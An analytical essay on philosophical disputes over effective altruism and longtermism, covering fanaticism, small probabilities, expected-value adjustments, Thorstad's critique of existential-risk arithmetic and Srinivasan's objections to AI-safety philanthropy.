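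Considered alone, a long shot never dominates bed nets, since the nets are more likely to do some good. But a person who cares about the total value of the world is very unsure what that total is. If her uncertainty is wide enough, the small, certain gain from nets barely changes her chance of reaching any given total, and the long shot can give her a better chance of reaching every one. The smaller the long shot's probability of success, the more uncertainty this requires.

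Wilkinson gives a sufficient condition for cases where the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a curve on which extreme values are much more likely than on a bell curve. The condition is that half of the probability lies further from the middle than v/ε. If the five members of Wiblin's team had become financiers, they would have saved about 2,900 people between them, so v/ε is about 2,900/0.0003, or 10 million lives. That is a tiny amount of uncertainty for someone adding up all the value in the universe. For Bostrom's calculation, v/ε is 10^9/10^-22, or 10^31 lives.

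According to Wilkinson, Tarsney's argument requires us to take long shots in many cases, with probabilities down to at least one in a billion and probably much lower. That range would easily include Wiblin's estimate. But the argument also implies that what a donor in London ought to do depends on how unsure she is about other planets, which Tarsney admits is implausible at first sight. Tarsney's more recent *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) defends the view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If he is right, Srinivasan can often rationally prefer the nets, but she can't assume that everyone who prefers the long shot has made a mistake.

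### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

MacAskill has since answered the objection himself, in a paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* starts from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and defends a stronger version, on which this is what matters most in today's most important decisions. According to *Summary*, a digest of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the strongest objections to their view. One of their answers, citing Wilkinson, is to suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical after all.

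They also point out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt, although the chance that it saves your life on a given trip is very small. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the examples but denies that they justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit. This criticism is fair, because wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, and doing so on every trip removes a substantial part of the lifetime risk of dying in a crash. The comparison shows that people shouldn't ignore a probability just because it is one in a million, but not how much they should give up for it. Srinivasan's objection is about what the donor gives up, which is the nets the money could have bought.

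### The point of view of the universe

Near the end of her essay, Srinivasan objects to the standpoint from which anyone would need a ceiling or a threshold, and she proposes neither. She says MacAskill tries to judge from "the point of view of the universe", a phrase she takes from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, but people can't avoid acting from their own point of view. In her example, a utilitarian should leave a bereaved friend to earn money for charity if that would do more good. Srinivasan thinks you should stay because it is your friend who is in distress, not because you have already done enough good elsewhere. If taking up the universal standpoint is optional, then nobody is obliged to weigh 10^52 possible future people against the living.

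This is a good reason to doubt that expected totals settle what a person must do. Beckstead and Thomas can accept it, because they argue about which prospects are better and don't insist that people must always choose the best one. The same reason lets Srinivasan avoid Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley, at least in the form that assumes a donor who cares about the total value of history.

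A less radical critic might keep the impartial standpoint but stop adding lives together, for example by caring about average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this may not help, because as the number of people we can't affect grows, maximising the average increasingly favours the same choices as adding up lives. Suppose 10 billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Raising them is better for the average, however many people we could create. But if there are also 10 trillion others at 1 whom we can't affect, raising the 10 billion lifts the average by about 0.001, while creating 100 billion new people lifts it by about 0.005.

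Srinivasan's rejection of the universal standpoint is a more fundamental objection, which this result doesn't affect. But the devil's trades do affect it, because they involve only one person's own years of life, with no strangers, future generations or impartial sum. The dying person decides entirely from their own point of view and still has to be reckless, timid or intransitive.

She might reply that timidity is reasonable here because additional years eventually add little to a life. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, though they cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for a classic statement of the view. It is more plausible than a ceiling on the value of saving other people, because a person may tire of living, but the billionth stranger rescued has as much to lose as the first. Her standpoint therefore makes it easier to refuse the devil's tickets, but gives her no similar reason to refuse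 when the prize is other people's lives.

Srinivasan can't avoid such choices, because she wants to help strangers too. Halfway through MacAskill's book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. Someone who has set aside £1,000 for strangers has already allowed for the claims of friends and family. If one charity will certainly save five people and another might save 1,000, the donor has to weigh numbers against probabilities, and the trades can start with that choice.

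Her standpoint also does not favour bed nets over AI safety. Most of her readers have no personal tie to the families who sleep under the nets, but an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill these readers' friends and children. For them, giving extra weight to the people they love strengthens only the case for AI safety.

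## Whether the numbers are arbitrary or self-serving

The debate over fanaticism takes the probabilities as given, but Srinivasan also complains that nobody knows them. She claims that a calculation becomes less useful as its figures become less certain, and that uncertain figures let people reach the conclusion they already wanted. These claims need separate tests, because someone can make a wild guess in good faith.

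### Telling tiny probabilities apart

Matthews had already made the first claim more sharply. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he considers a gift of $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that works on AI safety. The gift might lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10^-17, or by only 10^-66. With 10^52 future lives at stake, it would save 10^35 lives in the first case and a tiny fraction of one life in the second. Matthews had no faith that anyone could tell which figure was right.

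Alexander replied that nobody should use a number like 10^-66. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have just tied in a presidential election, and the researcher has won the lottery twice running. Alexander put the chance of all this at roughly 10^-65, ten times the effect that Matthews was prepared to consider for the donation. On this view, sceptics can also choose numbers that suit their conclusions, and Alexander added that people who may add zeros until the answer fits their intuition will never learn anything surprising.

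He also defended guesswork more generally. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that an average doctor gives patients four extra years of healthy life for each year of work, while donating a tenth of her $150,000 salary to an effective charity could provide 300. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 50, the donation would still provide more healthy years. Srinivasan's claim therefore needs a qualification, because a very uncertain calculation can still be useful if the options differ by more than the uncertainty.

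For AI safety, the gap may not be wide enough. On Wiblin's figures, a researcher's career saves about 800 times as many lives as a financier's donations to bed nets, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate a researcher's influence to within a factor of 800. Alexander's story doesn't help us decide whether the probability of making a difference is, say, 10^-5 or 10^-15. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the researcher saves 80,000 lives in the first case and less than a hundred-thousandth of a life in the second.

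Safety work could still have a tiny net effect, because it can backfire. The chances of preventing and of causing a catastrophe could each be an ordinary figure like 3 in 100 million, while the difference between them could be 10^-66, or negative.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, gave the worry about weak figures a mathematical form in a 2011 blog post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that we should combine any estimate with a prior, meaning what we would have believed about such a project before seeing the estimate. Suppose that the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s^2, and that an estimate E has an error with variance e^2. The adjusted value is:

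E × s^2 / (s^2 + e^2)

When the error grows in proportion to the estimate, larger estimates end up counting for less. If s is 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to about 0.01.

The formula can reverse the ranking of the two careers. Suppose we know accurately that the financier does 1 unit of good. Wiblin's figures then put the researcher at 800 units, and we might give that estimate an error of 800. If s is 1, the financier's figure stays close to 1 and the researcher's falls to about 1/800. Srinivasan mocks the idea of accounting for uncertainty within the model, but this way of doing so favours her bed nets. Bostrom accounted for it by multiplying by 1 per cent, which only reduces a number like 10^52 to 10^50.

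However, the result depends heavily on the prior. If s is 1, a project that does 800 times as much good as the financier is practically impossible, so almost no evidence could reveal one. If s is 1,000, the researcher's 800 shrinks only to about 490. A curve that makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does would also reduce the discount for big claims. Karnofsky's formula shows how to treat weak evidence consistently, but someone still has to guess s.

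### Thorstad's three mistakes

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that we should maximise the expected number of future lives, but objects to how longtermists calculate it. He first criticises the modest version of Bostrom's calculation, in which humanity lasts a billion years on Earth and lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-8 saves 10^8 lives.

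Thorstad says it is a mistake to state this reduction in terms of cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any point in the billion years. That period contains ten million centuries. If the risk in each is r, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − r)^10,000,000, which reaches even 10^-8 only if r is no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad prints 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, so in his blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad redescribes Bostrom's tiny change as cutting the risk per century more than 100,000-fold. He doubts that anyone alive today can do much about the risk in distant centuries.

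Bostrom could answer that an act needs to lower the risk by 10^-8 only for this century, provided that later centuries are nearly safe anyway. His arithmetic would then work, but it would depend on a large assumption about the future that is missing from the calculation.

Thorstad also accuses longtermists of ignoring background risk, by which he means the other dangers that remain when an intervention has dealt with one. People who escape one catastrophe may die in the next. To see how much this matters, suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk is r in every century. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to survive 1/r centuries in all, counting this one, so getting through is worth v/r. Now suppose that an act removes a fraction f of this century's risk and changes nothing later. The chance of getting through rises by f × r, and the gain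 is:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth one century, however long humanity could last. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more danger but saves a shorter future, and these two effects cancel.

If an act instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of one percentage point is worth a century when the risk is 1 per cent per century, but a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent. Thorstad concludes that people who argue for safety work by insisting the risk is high may be helping their opponents.

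Thorstad tests this on a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. On the most favourable of the estimate's three models, the programme saves a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20 per cent per century and a reduction that lasts only for this century, and gets a cost of $250 to $1,000 per year of life. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100.

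The third mistake concerns population. Longtermists often estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could hold, while demographers estimate how many are likely to be born. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only another 20 to 30 billion people ever live, compared with 10^16 in Bostrom's modest version. The projection covers only biological humans, and Thorstad acknowledges that populations of computer minds, on which Bostrom's large version relies, might be far more likely to expand.

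These corrections leave the case based on living people intact. On Wiblin's figures, a researcher still saves 480,000 of them in expectation. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per century and 10 billion people live in each century, Thorstad's formula gives a total of 6 million century-long lives. On these figures, including future generations makes the case about 12 times as strong, but no longer makes everything else negligible by comparison.

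### If the risk later falls

Thorstad's result assumes that the risk stays the same for ever. Some longtermists, including Ord, believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop to a very low level and stay there. AI gives this idea some support, since people may have to survive the creation of superintelligence only once, and a safe superintelligence might help to prevent other catastrophes. Whether the risk drops makes an enormous difference to the calculation. The table shows the value of removing 1 per cent of a 20 per cent risk this century.

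| Risk in each later century | Value of the act |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.01 centuries |
| 1 per cent | 0.2 centuries |
| 1 in a million | 2,000 centuries |
| 1 per cent chance of 1 in a million, otherwise 20 per cent | About 20 centuries |

The last row illustrates a reply by the philosopher Richard Chappell. He points out that nobody has to believe in the time of perils for it to matter. Anyone who gives it some credence has to include it in the expected value, and because so much more is at stake if it is true, a small credence is enough to dominate the sum. In this example, a credence of 1 per cent makes the act about 2,000 times as valuable as under constant risk, and even a credence of 1 in 200,000 would double its value.

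Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that the risk of extinction will average as little as 1 in a million per generation. Each generation would bear only a small part of the harm, so it has little incentive to make sacrifices for the others. And if one generation runs a risk of 1 in 10, then 100,000 others would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down that far.

Chappell is right that a critic can't drop a possibility from an expected-value calculation just by showing it is unlikely. But his reply makes the value of safety work depend on someone's credence about the next hundred million years, and I doubt any evidence could settle whether that credence should be 1 per cent or 1 in 10,000. Srinivasan's first claim is strongest here. Thorstad similarly concludes that if longtermists overlooked three factors this large, they have probably overlooked others.

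### The charge of self-flattery

Srinivasan's evidence that people believe in AI risk because it suits them is mostly a list of donors. She names Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who all made money in technology, and remarks that everyone would like to think their work has overwhelming humanitarian significance. The opening post of *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* rejects the charge, saying that everyone around GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism began with global poverty or, at GiveWell, American education. According to the post, hardly any of them had a background in computing, and they came to support AI safety after engaging with the arguments for years.

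This is a good defence of MacAskill's colleagues, but it doesn't cover the donors. Its view of flattery is also too narrow, since a philosopher with no background in computing might enjoy the thought of saving the world as much as a software millionaire would.

Karnofsky's change of mind is better evidence, because he described it in detail in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He first met MIRI's supporters in 2007, and most of them told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. He rejected that argument, and MIRI itself opposed it. Alexander had assured Matthews that the AI risk movement seldom used it. Karnofsky also noticed that few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views, and assumed that the experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish.

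In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the problem of AI risk, but not because they had an answer to it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Instead it got much favourable attention, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. By early 2015 he had concluded that he was wrong.

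Karnofsky publicly criticised MIRI at length in 2012, so he had some reason not to change his mind. But he says he came to trust arguments associated with effective altruists more as his opinion of the community improved. A group's errors commonly spread this way, as do its insights. He also concedes that his kind of philanthropy is "unavoidably driven by a large number of judgment calls", which is close to what Srinivasan says happens when the figures become too uncertain.

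By 2026 some of the starkest warnings about AI came from people inside the companies that sell it. Hubinger works for Anthropic, and Christiano sits on OpenAI's board. Warnings like theirs are hard to explain as simple self-interest, because they could lead to restrictions that cost these companies money.

But a company can also profit from such warnings. They advertise how powerful its products are, and a reputation for caution may win it customers. It may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

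Having motives like these doesn't make someone's argument wrong. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023) in *In defence of effective altruism*, calls "someone bad asserts p, therefore p is bad" the worst form of ad hominem. Anyone can check Bostrom's multiplication or Thorstad's algebra, regardless of who wrote it or why.

The inputs often can't be checked. Wiblin guessed that five good people would add a hundredth to the chance of solving the safety problem, and a reader has to rely partly on his judgement. If we suspect that people in the field overrate their influence tenfold, we should divide his estimate by ten, which reduces the researcher's advantage over the financier from 800-fold to 80-fold. Bias alone would have to inflate the estimate 800-fold to make the two careers equal. Srinivasan gives a reason to expect some bias but no way to judge its size.

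### Srinivasan's 2023 foreword

Srinivasan returned to the subject with a political argument in her foreword to *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a 2023 collection of critical essays on effective altruism, mostly about animal activism. In a passage quoted in Oxford Public Philosophy's *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, she complains that effective altruists see the movements for the rights of workers, women, Indigenous people, prisoners and others as negative examples, "not political formations from which to learn". She also wants critics to judge a movement by whom it empowers and silences, as well as by what it says about itself.

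This argument does not include the objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of future lives, and the volume's editors discuss longtermism only in their coda. Srinivasan is also more generous about effective altruists' motives than she was in 2015, and credits many of them with a real commitment to a better world.

*Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* nevertheless finds a point about expected value in Srinivasan's praise for the "radical political imagination" of liberation movements. People have to list possible futures before they can weigh them, and the futures that longtermists discuss tend to come from a few prominent voices or from science fiction. Activists who have thought hard about other ways to organise society might add some that are missing. This criticism is useful because a calculation that leaves out an outcome can go badly wrong, even if every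 probability in it is reasonable.

The same review observes that revolutionaries and longtermists recommend the same kind of gamble, an attempt to slightly raise a very small chance of an extremely good outcome. In 2015 Srinivasan treated the difficulty of putting an expected value on revolution as a weakness of the method. But anyone who thinks revolution is worth attempting without such a figure can't dismiss AI safety merely because its chance of success is unknown.
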